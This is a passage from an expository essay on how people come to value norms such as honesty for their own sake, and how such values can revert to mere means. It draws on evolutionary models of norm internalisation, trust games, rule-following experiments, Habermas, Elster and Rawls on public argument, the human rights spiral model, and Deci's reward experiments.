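People also copy those who are doing better than they are, which works against a norm that leaves its followers worse off. An altruistic norm survives small disturbances only if the strength of this copying, α, is less than (γ − s)/(1 − γ), or about 0.36 with the same figures. Gintis thinks this kind of copying is usually too weak to undermine an altruistic norm unless the norm leaves its followers much worse off.

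Gintis describes the altruistic norm as hitchhiking on the useful one, an idea he takes from Herbert Simon. If the useful norm raises fitness by 30 per cent, and the ability to absorb norms and the altruistic norm each lower it by 5 per cent, someone who absorbs both norms has a fitness of 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.3, or about 1.17, compared with 1 for someone who can absorb neither. She would do better still if she absorbed only the useful norm. Gintis doubts that selection could produce people who do this, because nothing marks a norm as useful or altruistic. A child hears that she must wash and that she must not lie from the same people in the same tone, and societies have often taught that immoral acts cause disease. An inborn filter that blocked one altruistic norm would still let many others through.

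Gintis uses honesty as one example. Telling the truth is usually to a person's advantage, so he thinks it may be a short step from telling it out of calculation to telling it because lying is wrong. A person who took that step would have turned an instrumental value into a terminal one, but nobody in his mathematical model does this. Children who can internalise the norm value it for its own sake as soon as they acquire it, as the trader's grandson did, and never hold it as a means. The model therefore explains why people are able to hold norms as ends, but not how someone who deals fairly for fear of a fine comes to value fair dealing itself.

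The same openness lets people internalise norms that harm everyone. Gintis argues that groups with such norms grow more slowly than others, and he tested this in a simulation of 256 groups of 100 people. Each group had its own norm, and these ranged from very harmful to very helpful for members' fitness. At the start, a tenth of each group could internalise norms and held their group's norm. In every round, about 5 per cent of each group's members moved to a neighbouring group and gave up their old group's norm. Within 100 rounds, more than 85 per cent of the population held their group's norm, and no groups with harmful norms remained.

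Societies have kept harmful customs for a long time, as Gintis acknowledges, and sanctions can help to sustain them. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which every contribution to a common fund made both the contributor and the group poorer. Yet players contributed more when they could punish one another. So the fact that people have internalised a norm is weak evidence that it does any good.

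### Internalisation in collective action

In Gintis's model, a person either holds a norm or does not. In Gavrilets and Richerson's *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), people can hold a norm more or less strongly, and they weigh it against their material interests. Group members can join in a shared task and can punish those who don't. According to NIMBioS, the research institute where Gavrilets worked, the task is either a struggle with nature, such as hunting or keeping off predators, or competition with neighbouring groups over such things as territory.

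Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, rebuilt essentially the same model and tried a wider range of norms. Each person inherits a number α between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to the norm (and has nothing to do with Gintis's α). In outline, she chooses whatever gives the highest value of

U = (1 − α)π + α(vₓx + vᵧy).

Here π is her material payoff, x is 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she doesn't, and y is 1 if she punishes shirkers and 0 if she doesn't. The norm's values for cooperating and punishing are vₓ and vᵧ.

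Suppose cooperating leaves her 0.3 worse off than shirking, and the norm gives cooperation a value of 0.5. She cooperates if 0.5α is greater than 0.3(1 − α), so α must be above 0.375. If she also expects to lose 0.2 through punishment for shirking, cooperating leaves her only 0.1 worse off, and a weaker conscience is enough, with any α above about 0.17.

In Kido and Takezawa's simulations, people lived in groups of 16 and faced the task 40 times per lifetime. At the start, α, which measures regard for norms, was no higher than 0.05. Individuals who earned more had more children, and groups that cooperated more were more likely to survive and multiply. Half of each group moved elsewhere each generation. After 30,000 generations, α had risen to between 0.2 and 0.4 under norms that put enough value on punishing shirkers, and more than 80 per cent of people cooperated.

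Norms that mainly promoted cooperation did much worse. When Kido and Takezawa's norm gave cooperation a value of 1 and punishment 0.5, only about 3 per cent of people ended up cooperating. They suggest that free riders can easily exploit people who take such a norm to heart, so selection works against taking norms to heart at all. Gavrilets and Richerson had also found that promoting participation alone was ineffective. Cooperation under Kido and Takezawa's norm rose above 70 per cent when they started the population with a moderate tendency to copy the majority, a tendency that could have evolved because it helps people learn other things.

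The average value of α does not show how much people within a population differ. In the societies that punishment sustains, some people have strongly internalised the norm of punishing. Others care only about payoffs and cooperate to avoid being punished by the first group, so their cooperation is purely instrumental. Gavrilets and Richerson likewise found small numbers of people at the extremes, some willing to make any sacrifice for the group and some immune to norms altogether. Almost everyone in a community can therefore follow a norm even when only some of them value it for its own sake.

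These results depend on people's willingness to punish others even at a loss to themselves. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement about how common such punishment is, and what motivates it, outside Western societies and artificial economic games. The simulations also take the content of the norm as given. Dutta (2021), in *The whip and the Bible*, instead treats internalisation as the result of effort by parents, schools and peers, and asks when a group will work to change what its members want and when it will rely on incentives. For example, a town with few inspectors would have more reason to teach its apprentices to value honesty.

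### When a conscience pays its owner

A conscience might also spread because it benefits the person who has it, without competition between groups. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush can give away a lie and cause great embarrassment, but people who need someone trustworthy will look for a person who blushes when she lies.

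A small game shows when this works. Two players play once. The first decides whether to trust the second. If she doesn't, both earn 1. If she does, the second player can honour her trust, so that both earn 2, or betray it, so that she earns 0 and he earns 3. A second player who cares only about earnings will betray her. If she expects this, she won't trust him, and both will earn 1 instead of 2.

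Now suppose some people feel guilt when they betray someone, and the guilt is as bad for them as losing an amount g. Betrayal is then worth 3 − g to them, so they will honour trust if g is greater than 1. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study such cases, called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people act on their preferences, including guilt, but how fast each type multiplies depends only on its material earnings. The second player's earnings are as follows.

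| Situation | With guilt | Without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| First player can see his type | 2 | 1 |
| Type hidden, first player trusts him | 2 | 3 |
| Type hidden, first player does not trust him | 1 | 1 |

So guilt pays if it is visible and does not pay if it is hidden. Most real cases lie in between. Let a be the chance that a first player trusts someone who feels guilt, and b the chance that she trusts someone who does not. The first type earns 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a on average, and the second earns 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. A conscience therefore pays when

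a > 2b.

People must trust those with a conscience more than twice as often as those without one. This seems likely in a small town where everyone knows the traders, but not on a road full of travellers who never come back.

These chances depend on how well the first players can judge character. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, assume that some first players can recognise a second player's type and others cannot. With the payoffs above, the poor judges will trust a stranger only if more than half of the population has a conscience. Below that level, only the good judges trust anyone, and second players with a conscience do better than those without as long as there are some good judges. Above it, the poor judges trust everyone, and second players with a conscience do better only if good judges make up more than half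 of the first players.

Judging character also takes effort. If checking a stranger lowers the checker's payoff by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when between 10 and 90 per cent of people have a conscience. Below that range it is better to trust nobody, and above it, it is better to trust everybody and accept an occasional betrayal. In *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts*, Brennan, Güth and Kliemt (1997) let first players choose each time whether to check. If the check is completely reliable, a population that starts above 10 per cent moves to 90 per cent and stays there. One that starts below 10 per cent slowly loses its conscientious members, because first players occasionally trust by mistake and people without a conscience gain more from these mistakes. If people instead inherit the ability to judge character, Güth and colleagues find that the population keeps circling around a mix of honest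 and dishonest people without settling.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the question more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), where people could evolve any preferences, not just guilt or its absence. Both players in their games choose at once, so the results do not carry over exactly to the trust game. If players always know each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if no other way of playing would give everyone a higher material payoff. If they never know, they end up acting as though they cared only about their own material payoffs. Even a small chance of learning each other's preferences can make a wasteful outcome unstable, because newcomers can cooperate when they recognise one another and otherwise behave like everyone else.

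The signal's clarity matters more here than its frequency. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that however often people see a signal, it cannot upset an outcome in which each player would do strictly worse by changing course alone if it reveals almost nothing about a person's preferences. A clear signal, such as an unmistakable blush, can therefore upset such an outcome even if it is rare.

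Cheats would also benefit from blushing at the right moments. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that self-interested people have good reason to prefer partners who find it rewarding in itself to, for example, share food. It adds that motives are hard to see, so a signal of them is reliable only if it requires a sacrifice. Giving customers full weight for twenty years might be such a signal, since a trader who didn't care about honesty would have found it hard to pass up so many chances to cheat.

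The trader could not come to value honesty for itself simply by deciding to. The trust game requires no such decision, because some people feel guilt and others don't, and the customers' choices determine which type becomes more common. The model needs only a reluctance to betray that is stronger than the temptation, whether it comes from concern for the other player or a wish to avoid losing sleep.

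### Children and traffic lights

Experiments with young children suggest that people take up rules readily and treat them as binding on others. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game with arbitrary rules. A puppet then asked to join in and made a move that broke the rules. In a control condition, it made the same movement where it broke no rule. Children of both ages protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had made a mistake, although the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

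The control condition shows that the children did not simply dislike the movement. They also had nothing obvious to gain from correcting a puppet, unless they hoped to please the adult who had taught them the game. But objecting to someone else's mistake takes little effort, and the experiment does not show that the children would have kept to the rules themselves if that had meant giving something up. It also doesn't appear to show an instrumental value becoming a terminal one, since the children seem to have treated the rules as binding from the start rather than first obeying them for some reward.

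In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measured adults' willingness to follow a rule at their own expense. Each participant guided a figure across a computer screen past five traffic lights and lost money for every second the walk took. The rule in the instructions was to wait at each red light until it turned green, but there was no penalty for crossing on red. The researchers then grouped participants who had waited for similar lengths of time and had them play a game in which each member decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Contributions held up over repeated rounds among those who had waited longest but declined among the rule-breakers.

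This suggests that some people have a general disposition to follow rules, both at an imaginary traffic light and in dealings with others. It also fits the simulated societies, in which some people gave norms a lot of weight and others gave them none.

### Whether people only fear exposure

A sceptic could argue that the participants obeyed the rule because they feared what others might think. They knew that a researcher would see their choices, and a lifetime of praise and blame could have left them uneasy about breaking a rule even when there was no risk. If so, their obedience was still instrumental, and they merely overestimated the chance of being caught.

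In a 2006 study by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, one person divided ten dollars with a stranger. The divider could instead take nine dollars and leave, and the stranger would never learn that there had been any money to divide. About a third did this. They could have stayed and kept all ten dollars, or kept nine and given the stranger one, so they were trying neither to make as much money as possible nor to be generous. They seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing someone who expected a share, since almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger would not have learned about the game in any case.

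This explanation is harder to apply to all rule-following. In *Why People Follow Rules* (2025), Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo report online experiments with 14,034 participants, acting alone and anonymously. Between 55 and 70 per cent followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, although breaking it hurt nobody and brought no punishment. Gächter and colleagues attribute this partly to respect for rules as such and partly to what people thought others did and approved of.

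The second of these influences gives the sceptic some support, since caring what others approve of is close to caring what they would say. A participant at home might still imagine a disapproving researcher, but he would be disapproving of a harmless act by a person he cannot identify and will never meet. If imagining this is enough to make her give up money, her motive is no longer much like an ordinary fear of consequences. Perhaps she began by minding what others would think and now minds the act itself, which is how Hartley thought conscience developed.

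Even so, the person who waits at the red light hardly values waiting for its own sake, because she has only just heard of the rule. Her waiting is a constitutive end, which means she wants it as a way of doing what the rules require. The apprentice's honesty may be the same. If the town dropped its rule and everyone came to accept short weight as normal, an apprentice who cared only about following the local rules would start giving short weight too. An apprentice who valued fair dealing itself would keep giving full weight, and would probably tell his neighbours why they should.

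## How public argument turns strategic agreement into conviction

Suppose the townspeople meet to decide whether to abolish the fine for selling short weight. The trader wants to keep it because it hurts her dishonest competitors more than it hurts her. She can hardly tell a room full of customers that, so she argues that every buyer deserves what he pays for. Other traders disagree, and she has to defend what she said.

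Children take up many norms by imitating adults and responding to praise and blame, without any such argument. The meeting raises the possibility that adults can also adopt a norm through discourse, meaning the public exchange of reasons, as opposed to threats, payments or silent imitation. If so, people who first agreed to a norm because it suited them might come to believe in it because they had to defend it.

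### Habermas on success and understanding

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of how exchanging reasons differs from other ways of influencing people. *The theory of communicative action* (2005), a chapter on his philosophy, explains that someone acting strategically aims at success and treats other people as objects to manipulate, while someone acting communicatively aims at mutual understanding and treats them as subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, he had earlier drawn a similar contrast between "work", in which people choose efficient means to their ends, and "interaction", in which they coordinate through norms they agree on.

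Habermas thought that anyone who speaks communicatively claims at once that what she says is true, that it is right by norms her hearers could accept, and that she means it. A hearer can challenge any of these claims, and she then owes him a reason. If he still disagrees, they can set aside their other business and argue about the claim, judging it only on the strength of the arguments. A strategic speaker owes her hearers no reasons and may threaten, pay or mislead them, because she needs their agreement only as a means.

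Habermas also held that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech. A lie works only if the hearer thinks it is honest, so even the trader who cares only about her competitors has to seem to offer reasons in good faith.

This contrast concerns how people treat their listeners, and it does not correspond to the contrast between instrumental and terminal values. The trader could explain honestly that the fine is good for business, and a zealot could lie to promote something he values for its own sake. So a speaker can stop manipulating people and start reasoning with them without changing her values. But she is now open to reasons, and one of them might lead her to start caring about fair dealing.

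### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

The political theorist Jon Elster asked what happens when people argue without being open to reasons. He studied the debates of two assemblies that wrote constitutions, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791. He drew on Habermas and on Thomas Schelling, an economist who analysed threats and promises in bargaining. Elster concluded that even delegates with purely selfish aims often had to argue as if they were impartial, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

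Selfish delegates have several reasons to appeal to principle. An open appeal to self-interest invites contempt and gives nobody else a reason to agree. A principled argument might persuade someone, and it makes the speaker look harder to bargain down. Negotiators disguise their threats for similar reasons. In Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally who would do them justice. He added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone and was only describing a natural consequence. He was presenting a threat, which he could choose whether to carry out, as a warning about something outside his control.

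Speakers who appeal to principle for strategic reasons are limited in what they can ask for. A principle that matches the speaker's interests perfectly will look like an excuse, so the trader will be more convincing if the rule she defends also puts her at some disadvantage. She also has to be consistent. Suppose she sells firewood in bundles of no fixed size, and a customer asks whether buyers of firewood also deserve what they pay for. If she says no, everyone will see that she never believed in her principle, but if she says yes, she has to start measuring firewood, which she hadn't planned to do.

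This explains how hypocrisy can improve what people do, but not how it could change what they value. The trader may measure her firewood only because she fears looking like a fraud, and if everyone forgot what she had said at the meeting, she might go back to selling loose bundles. In his 1986 essay *The Market and the Forum*, Elster pointed out that theorists who expect public debate to improve people's preferences must also make a psychological assumption, that nobody can keep praising the common good insincerely without eventually coming to care about it. He did not think they could take this for granted.

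The pressure to be consistent can also prevent people from changing their minds. James Madison, who took detailed notes at the Philadelphia convention, said in old age that its secrecy had been essential. He thought the delegates would have felt bound to defend their first positions if they had committed themselves in public, whereas behind closed doors each man kept an opinion only as long as he was satisfied that it was right. So an audience may make speakers less willing to learn from one another, even if it makes them sound more impartial. If the trader had begun by opposing the fine in public, consistency would have kept her on that side.

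### Whether arguing for a view changes one's own

Psychologists have tested something close to Elster's missing assumption. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people find inconsistency between their thoughts unpleasant and try to resolve it. He called this state cognitive dissonance. Someone who has argued for a view she rejects can resolve the inconsistency by coming to accept the view. In experiments on induced compliance, researchers persuade people to act against their own opinions and then ask them again what they think.

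The theory predicts that people who freely argue for a view will move further toward it than people who were told to argue for it or were paid well, because orders or money let people explain their behaviour without changing their minds. For decades experimenters reported this result. In a 1983 study, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to write in favour of it. They found a very large effect of free choice, but had only ten students in each group.

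Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which the students strongly opposed. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group wrote the same kind of essay after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, who could also refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Students had at most five minutes to write and believed that a committee would use what they wrote. Most had given their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier, and all gave it right after writing, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9 (strong agreement).

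| Essay | Average change in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| For the unpopular policy, free to refuse | +1.00 |
| For the unpopular policy, told to write | +0.97 |
| On other topics, free to refuse | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse changed their views no more than students who were simply given instructions, although they felt freer. This is strong evidence against the version of the theory that requires free choice. But students who argued for the policy moved about half a point further than those who wrote about something else, so arguing for a view seems to shift people towards it a little. The students who argued for the policy still firmly opposed it afterwards, with average scores of 2.6 and 2.7.

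It is less clear why they moved. Students who wrote for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as Festinger would have expected. Yet among those who had written for it freely, the more conflicted students were less favourable to it, and Vaidis and colleagues found no evidence that discomfort caused the change. They could not rule out that the students had persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Habermas would prefer this explanation, because it would mean that a trader who changed her mind while trying to win a debate had learned something from a good argument, rather than only making her opinions more consistent to escape discomfort.

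The experiment is a weak test of conversion. A student can come to view higher fees more favorably because he has thought of new benefits, such as better libraries, without valuing anything new for its own sake. He also wrote for only a few minutes to a committee he would never meet, whereas the trader may have to repeat her principle for years to people who remember it. No one knows whether such small shifts add up or fade.

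### Why it pays to call a value terminal

The trader has told the meeting that the fine brings in customers from other towns. An opponent replies that a neighbouring town abolished its fine last year and lost no trade. She can dispute his example, or she can say that cheating is wrong whether or not it drives customers away. The second answer makes his example irrelevant, because evidence about results can undermine only an instrumental value. People in a dispute therefore have an incentive to present their instrumental values as terminal ones.

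Appealing to principle also helps in bargaining. If the trader admits that she wants the fine for business reasons, the other traders can offer her a better stall in return for dropping it. If she calls the fine a matter of principle, the same offer sounds like a bribe, and they may not make it. Her opponents have the same incentive, and might reply that the fine violates their liberty. The town will then be arguing about ultimate values instead of trade, and a year's accounts, which might have settled the original disagreement, will no longer help.

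Because of this incentive, what people say in public about their deepest values is poor evidence of what those values are. Someone who calls freedom sacred in an argument may back down as soon as a friend explains the benefits of order. Her terminal values may have changed, but it could equally be that freedom was never as basic to her as she claimed.

People who make such claims may also come to believe them. The trader might repeat that fair weighing is a matter of principle until she sincerely thinks so, yet still give a stranger short weight on her last afternoon. She would then have changed her opinion of herself but not her reasons for weighing fairly. Or she might change enough that she would be ashamed to cheat even him. The incentive to exaggerate can therefore produce false reports of conversion and, if making the claims changes people enough, some real conversions.

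### Rawls on how a truce could become toleration

The American philosopher John Rawls described a slower process that doesn't depend on hypocrisy. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, he argues that a constitution based only on self-interest or group interest is a modus vivendi, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps because it can't expect to do better by fighting. Rawls wanted to know how people with opposing religions and philosophies could come to support the same principles for better reasons.

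His main example is religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants generally agreed that a ruler ought to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, but disagreed about which religion was true. Where neither side could win, they might accept toleration to avoid endless war, but each would have had reason to abandon it once it became strong enough to impose its faith.

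In 1598 Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which allowed Protestants to worship in many places, and he let them keep garrisons in fortified towns. The crown broke their military power in the 1620s but left them their right to worship. Louis XIV withdrew that right in 1685, when the Protestants could no longer resist him. His decision shows how little protection a truce gives the weaker side, though one king's decision doesn't reveal what most French Catholics valued. Toleration had lasted more than fifty years after the Protestants lost their fortresses, so something besides the balance of power must have helped sustain it.

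In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls suggests that a society can improve on a modus vivendi in two steps. In the first, which leads to what he calls a constitutional consensus, people come to accept certain political rights and democratic procedures as principles and no longer as the terms of a truce. He thinks this is possible because few people have worked out exactly what their religion or philosophy implies about politics. A Catholic can get used to living under toleration, see that it works, and come to approve of it without asking whether it fits Catholic doctrine. If she later notices a conflict, she may revise her understanding of the doctrine instead of giving up toleration.

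Rawls names three things that help make such a consensus stable. The constitution settles basic rights and takes them off the political agenda, so the parties no longer have to fight over them at every election. People argue about those rights using ordinary evidence and reasoning that everyone can check. Public life encourages people to be reasonable and meet others halfway, so each side gradually learns to trust the other to keep its word.

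A constitutional consensus is shallow, because people who accept the same rights may not agree on what justifies them. It is also narrow, because it covers elections and some political liberties but little else. The second step depends more on argument. A Catholic party that wants a majority has to persuade Protestants and unbelievers, and it can't do this by citing the Pope, so it has to develop reasons they could accept. New disputes about what the constitution means push judges and politicians to do the same, and people who want to settle questions about education or poverty find that a short list of rights is not enough.

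If all goes well, the result is an overlapping consensus, whose members accept the same political conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. A Catholic might hold that faith is worthless unless a person comes to it freely, while an unbeliever might think it important that people lead their own lives. Rawls's test of whether they have reached this point is a version of the removal test: whether either side, if it became dominant, would go on tolerating the other.

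Rawls offers this as a possible course of events, not as a historical study. It would take generations, so many of the people who value toleration at the end would never have valued it as a means, just as the trader's grandson never valued honesty that way. Someone who went through the whole process would change in the first step mainly by getting used to toleration, much as Mill thought people get used to virtue. She may need no new argument until she has to defend toleration to someone else.

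A value can also pass Rawls's test without being terminal. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that force cannot save souls because it cannot make anyone sincerely believe. A ruler convinced by this would tolerate dissenters even if he could easily crush them, but only because he thought persecution didn't work. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 that moderate penalties might make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. If Proast persuaded the ruler, the ruler would start to persecute. Toleration held on Locke's grounds can therefore survive a change in the balance of power, but a ruler who valued it for its own sake would also keep it if he came to believe that persecution worked.

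### Whether a stable truce is enough

Some critics think Rawls asks for too much. John Gray defends modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), arguing that people whose values conflict need institutions that let them live together in peace, but not agreement on principles of justice. A truce is attractive because it lets people enter politics with their actual convictions, including the belief that their neighbours are damned, and requires only that they keep the peace. Other critics accept Rawls's first step but think a constitutional consensus gives a society all the stability it needs.

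A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a religious group would gain V by imposing its faith, would win a war with probability p, and would lose C by fighting whether it won or not. If it cares only about these results, it breaks the truce when

pV > C.

Let V be 10 and C be 6. With an even chance of winning, the group expects to gain 5 and lose 6, so it keeps the peace. If its chances rise to 0.8, it expects to gain 8 and still lose 6, so it attacks. Now suppose its members also value toleration for its own sake, and persecuting their neighbours would be as bad for them as losing another 4. Then even certain victory would leave them no better off than peace.

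But the critics can point out that the group would also keep the peace, whatever its chances of winning, if the war meant a loss of 10. In some truces, the members of different churches share streets, businesses and grandchildren, so nobody could win a religious war without unacceptable losses. And a weakly held terminal value, worth 1 instead of 4, would not stop the group whose chances had risen to 0.8.

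Rawls wants more because V, C and p can all change. Neighbourhoods separate, one church grows faster than another, and a new weapon makes war less damaging for the stronger side. People who know that their neighbours are only waiting for better odds have to keep watching those odds, and may attack first out of fear. This is a good reason to prefer an overlapping consensus where people can reach one, but it doesn't show that they can. If they can't, the prospect of a damaging war is a better safeguard than a consensus that people profess but don't hold.

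Another worry is that a philosopher who seeks principles everyone will support may end up flattering whoever is in power. Rawls (1989) replies in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* that a political conception of justice is not one a dominant group tailors to justify the results it wants, and does not presuppose any one religion or philosophy. His account would fail by its own standard if the weaker side accepted toleration only because the stronger side had set the terms.

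### Governments held to their words

Political scientists have looked for a similar change in governments that abuse human rights. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a "spiral model" based on eleven countries, including Chile, Kenya and Czechoslovakia. *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* lists its five stages: repression, denial, tactical concessions, prescriptive status and rule-consistent behaviour.

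A government represses its opponents and keeps them too weak or frightened to protest. If they manage to get information out, foreign activists publicise it and press other governments to act. The repressive government then denies the charges, or says that its treatment of its citizens is nobody else's business. When it begins to lose aid or reputation under the pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners or signing a declaration. It means to give up little by doing so. But it has stopped denying that human rights apply to it, and its critics can quote its promises. Its opponents at home also have more room to organise.

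If pressure from abroad and at home continues, the government may give human rights prescriptive status by ratifying treaties, changing its laws and setting up ways for citizens to complain. Its officials start to discuss whether they have broken the rules instead of whether the rules apply. In the last stage, they follow the rules routinely. Bargaining drives the early stages, argument matters more in the middle, and habit and institutions take over at the end. The stage of tactical concessions is the hypocrisy Elster describes on a larger scale, with foreign activists and domestic opponents as the audience that insists on consistency.

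Czechoslovakia shows both the strength of the process and its limits. In 1975 its communist government signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states recognised Europe's borders and promised to respect human rights. The government wanted the borders recognised and expected the promises to cause little trouble. In January 1977, a group of citizens published Charter 77, which described how the government was breaking its commitments. The authorities arrested and harassed the signatories for years. In 1989 the government fell, and Václav Havel, one of the Charter's first spokesmen, became president.

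The state had gone from repressing its critics to respecting their rights, but the men who signed at Helsinki had not changed their minds. People who already believed in human rights had replaced them. The spiral model can therefore be right about a country even if none of its rulers is converted. A country that fits the model is evidence of conversion only if the same officials, or at least the same party, stay in power and keep to the norm after the pressure has gone.

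In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013) revised the model because many governments had committed themselves to human rights without complying. They gave more attention to what brings about compliance, and distinguished coercion, rewards and sanctions, persuasion, and help for governments that lack the capacity to comply. Capacity matters because some governments don't control their own police or territory, so their leaders' conviction alone won't stop a militia from torturing people. They also set out conditions that make compliance more likely, including democratic institutions and a government's vulnerability to outside pressure on its economy or reputation. The 2013 book also covers great powers, companies and guerrilla groups.

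The revision makes the model more believable, but it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of conviction. A government may comply because it fears sanctions, wants a loan or has trained its police. *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* also raises the question of whether these mechanisms always help one another. A minister who might have come to respect prisoners' rights for their own sake could instead learn to see them as a condition for getting a loan.

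### Telling persuasion from pressure

If public argument does convert people, researchers should be able to observe it in negotiations, where diplomats exchange reasons for months and keep records. In the 1990s, German scholars of international relations hoped that Habermas's work could help explain how states manage to cooperate. *Theoretical paradise* (2005), by Nicole Deitelhoff and Harald Müller, describes the gap they wanted to fill. Theories of rational bargaining explain why states would want to cooperate, but not how they come to trust each other enough to do it, perhaps by persuading each other.

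Researchers had trouble telling arguing from bargaining. Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) found that negotiators give reasons at every stage, and that pure truth-seeking is as rare as a pure exchange of demands and threats. A negotiator's words alone don't show whether he is arguing or bargaining. When a diplomat says that a proposal would be unfair to poor countries, he may be trying to work out what is fair, or he may represent a poor country and want a better deal. The difference lies in his attitude to his listeners, which transcripts don't record. Deitelhoff and Müller had this difficulty in their own research, and *The Frankfurt School and International Relations* (2005) reports that scholars have struggled to find clear cases of communicative action in diplomacy.

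Part of the confusion comes from equating the distinction between bargaining and arguing with the one between strategic and communicative action. *From bargaining to arguing, from strategic to communicative action?* criticizes researchers for using arguing and communicative action almost as synonyms, as if everyone who switches from making demands to giving reasons must also have stopped pursuing his own advantage. Elster's hypocrites are a counterexample, since they argue strategically. A negotiator can also bargain in good faith, stating openly what he wants and what he would give for it.

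Argument can still have an effect. *Between communicative action and strategic action* (2004) examined how the European Union settled its position in world trade talks on telecommunications, and concluded that bargaining alone does not explain important parts of those negotiations. But a negotiator can change his position because he has learned a fact about telephone markets, which affects his view of the means but not his ends.

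Jeffrey Checkel looked for deeper changes among people who work in or with European institutions. In a collection of studies published in 2005, he distinguished three ways they might come to follow an institution's norms. Some calculate that doing so serves their interests. Others learn the role that colleagues expect of them and play it without much thought. A third group becomes convinced that the norms are right, and only this group has changed in the way Habermas hoped. The studies found some examples of each, but the institutions generally had weaker effects than the researchers had expected, and people's experience in their home countries often mattered more. Liesbet Hooghe, for instance, found that senior officials of the European Commission who supported its norms had mostly acquired their views before they arrived.

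Checkel's earlier work on the Council of Europe suggested that argument persuades people most easily when they are new to a problem, have few settled beliefs about it, respect the speaker, and are talking in private. The condition of privacy fits Madison's recollection of Philadelphia. It also suggests that no single setting achieves everything Elster's theorists wanted. An older colleague at supper is more likely to convince the trader than an opponent at the town meeting is, but her customers can hold her only to what she says at the meeting.

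## How things valued for their own sake become mere means

Suppose the trader has come to value fair dealing for its own sake, and the town then starts paying a bonus to every shop that passes its inspections. The bonus gives her a second reason to be honest, which may simply add to the first. But she might also come to think of honest weighing as something she does for the bonus, and stop caring about it otherwise. Her terminal value would then have become instrumental.

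This would be hard to notice while the money lasted. Let i be the strength of her wish to deal fairly for its own sake, r the strength of the motive the bonus adds, and c the amount by which the bonus weakens that wish. Her total motive is i before the bonus, i − c + r during it, and i − c after it ends. If i is 5, r is 4 and c is 2, the total rises from 5 to 7 while the town pays her, making her more reliable, then falls to 3 when the payments stop, leaving her less reliable than she was at the start.

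If someone who values honesty for its own sake is paid a bonus for being honest, the bonus may weaken that concern, an effect economists call crowding out. Honesty becomes a mere means only if the concern disappears entirely, so that she cares about honesty only for the bonus. To measure the weakening, researchers have to give people a reward and then actually take it away, rather than just imagine its removal.

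### Paying for puzzles and drawings

The psychologist Edward Deci published three such experiments in 1971. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, explain that most psychologists at the time would have expected c to be zero, because they thought a reward increased a behaviour while the reward lasted and the behaviour then returned to its old level. Deci suspected that it would fall below that level. People who take money for something they enjoy may start to see the money as the cause of their behaviour and lose the sense of acting on their own initiative.

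In Deci's first experiment, 24 participants worked on three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on different days. In the middle of the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and a hidden observer timed how long each person kept working on the puzzles rather than reading magazines or doing something else. In the second session, Deci paid half the participants a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told the paid group the money had run out. From the first session's break to the third's, the paid group's time on the puzzles fell relative to the unpaid group's, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant.

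Deci also paid one of two teams of headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. He took speed as a sign of interest, though people may also work fast because they want to finish sooner. In the third experiment, he praised people for their puzzle-solving instead of paying them, and they stayed interested while an unpraised group lost interest.

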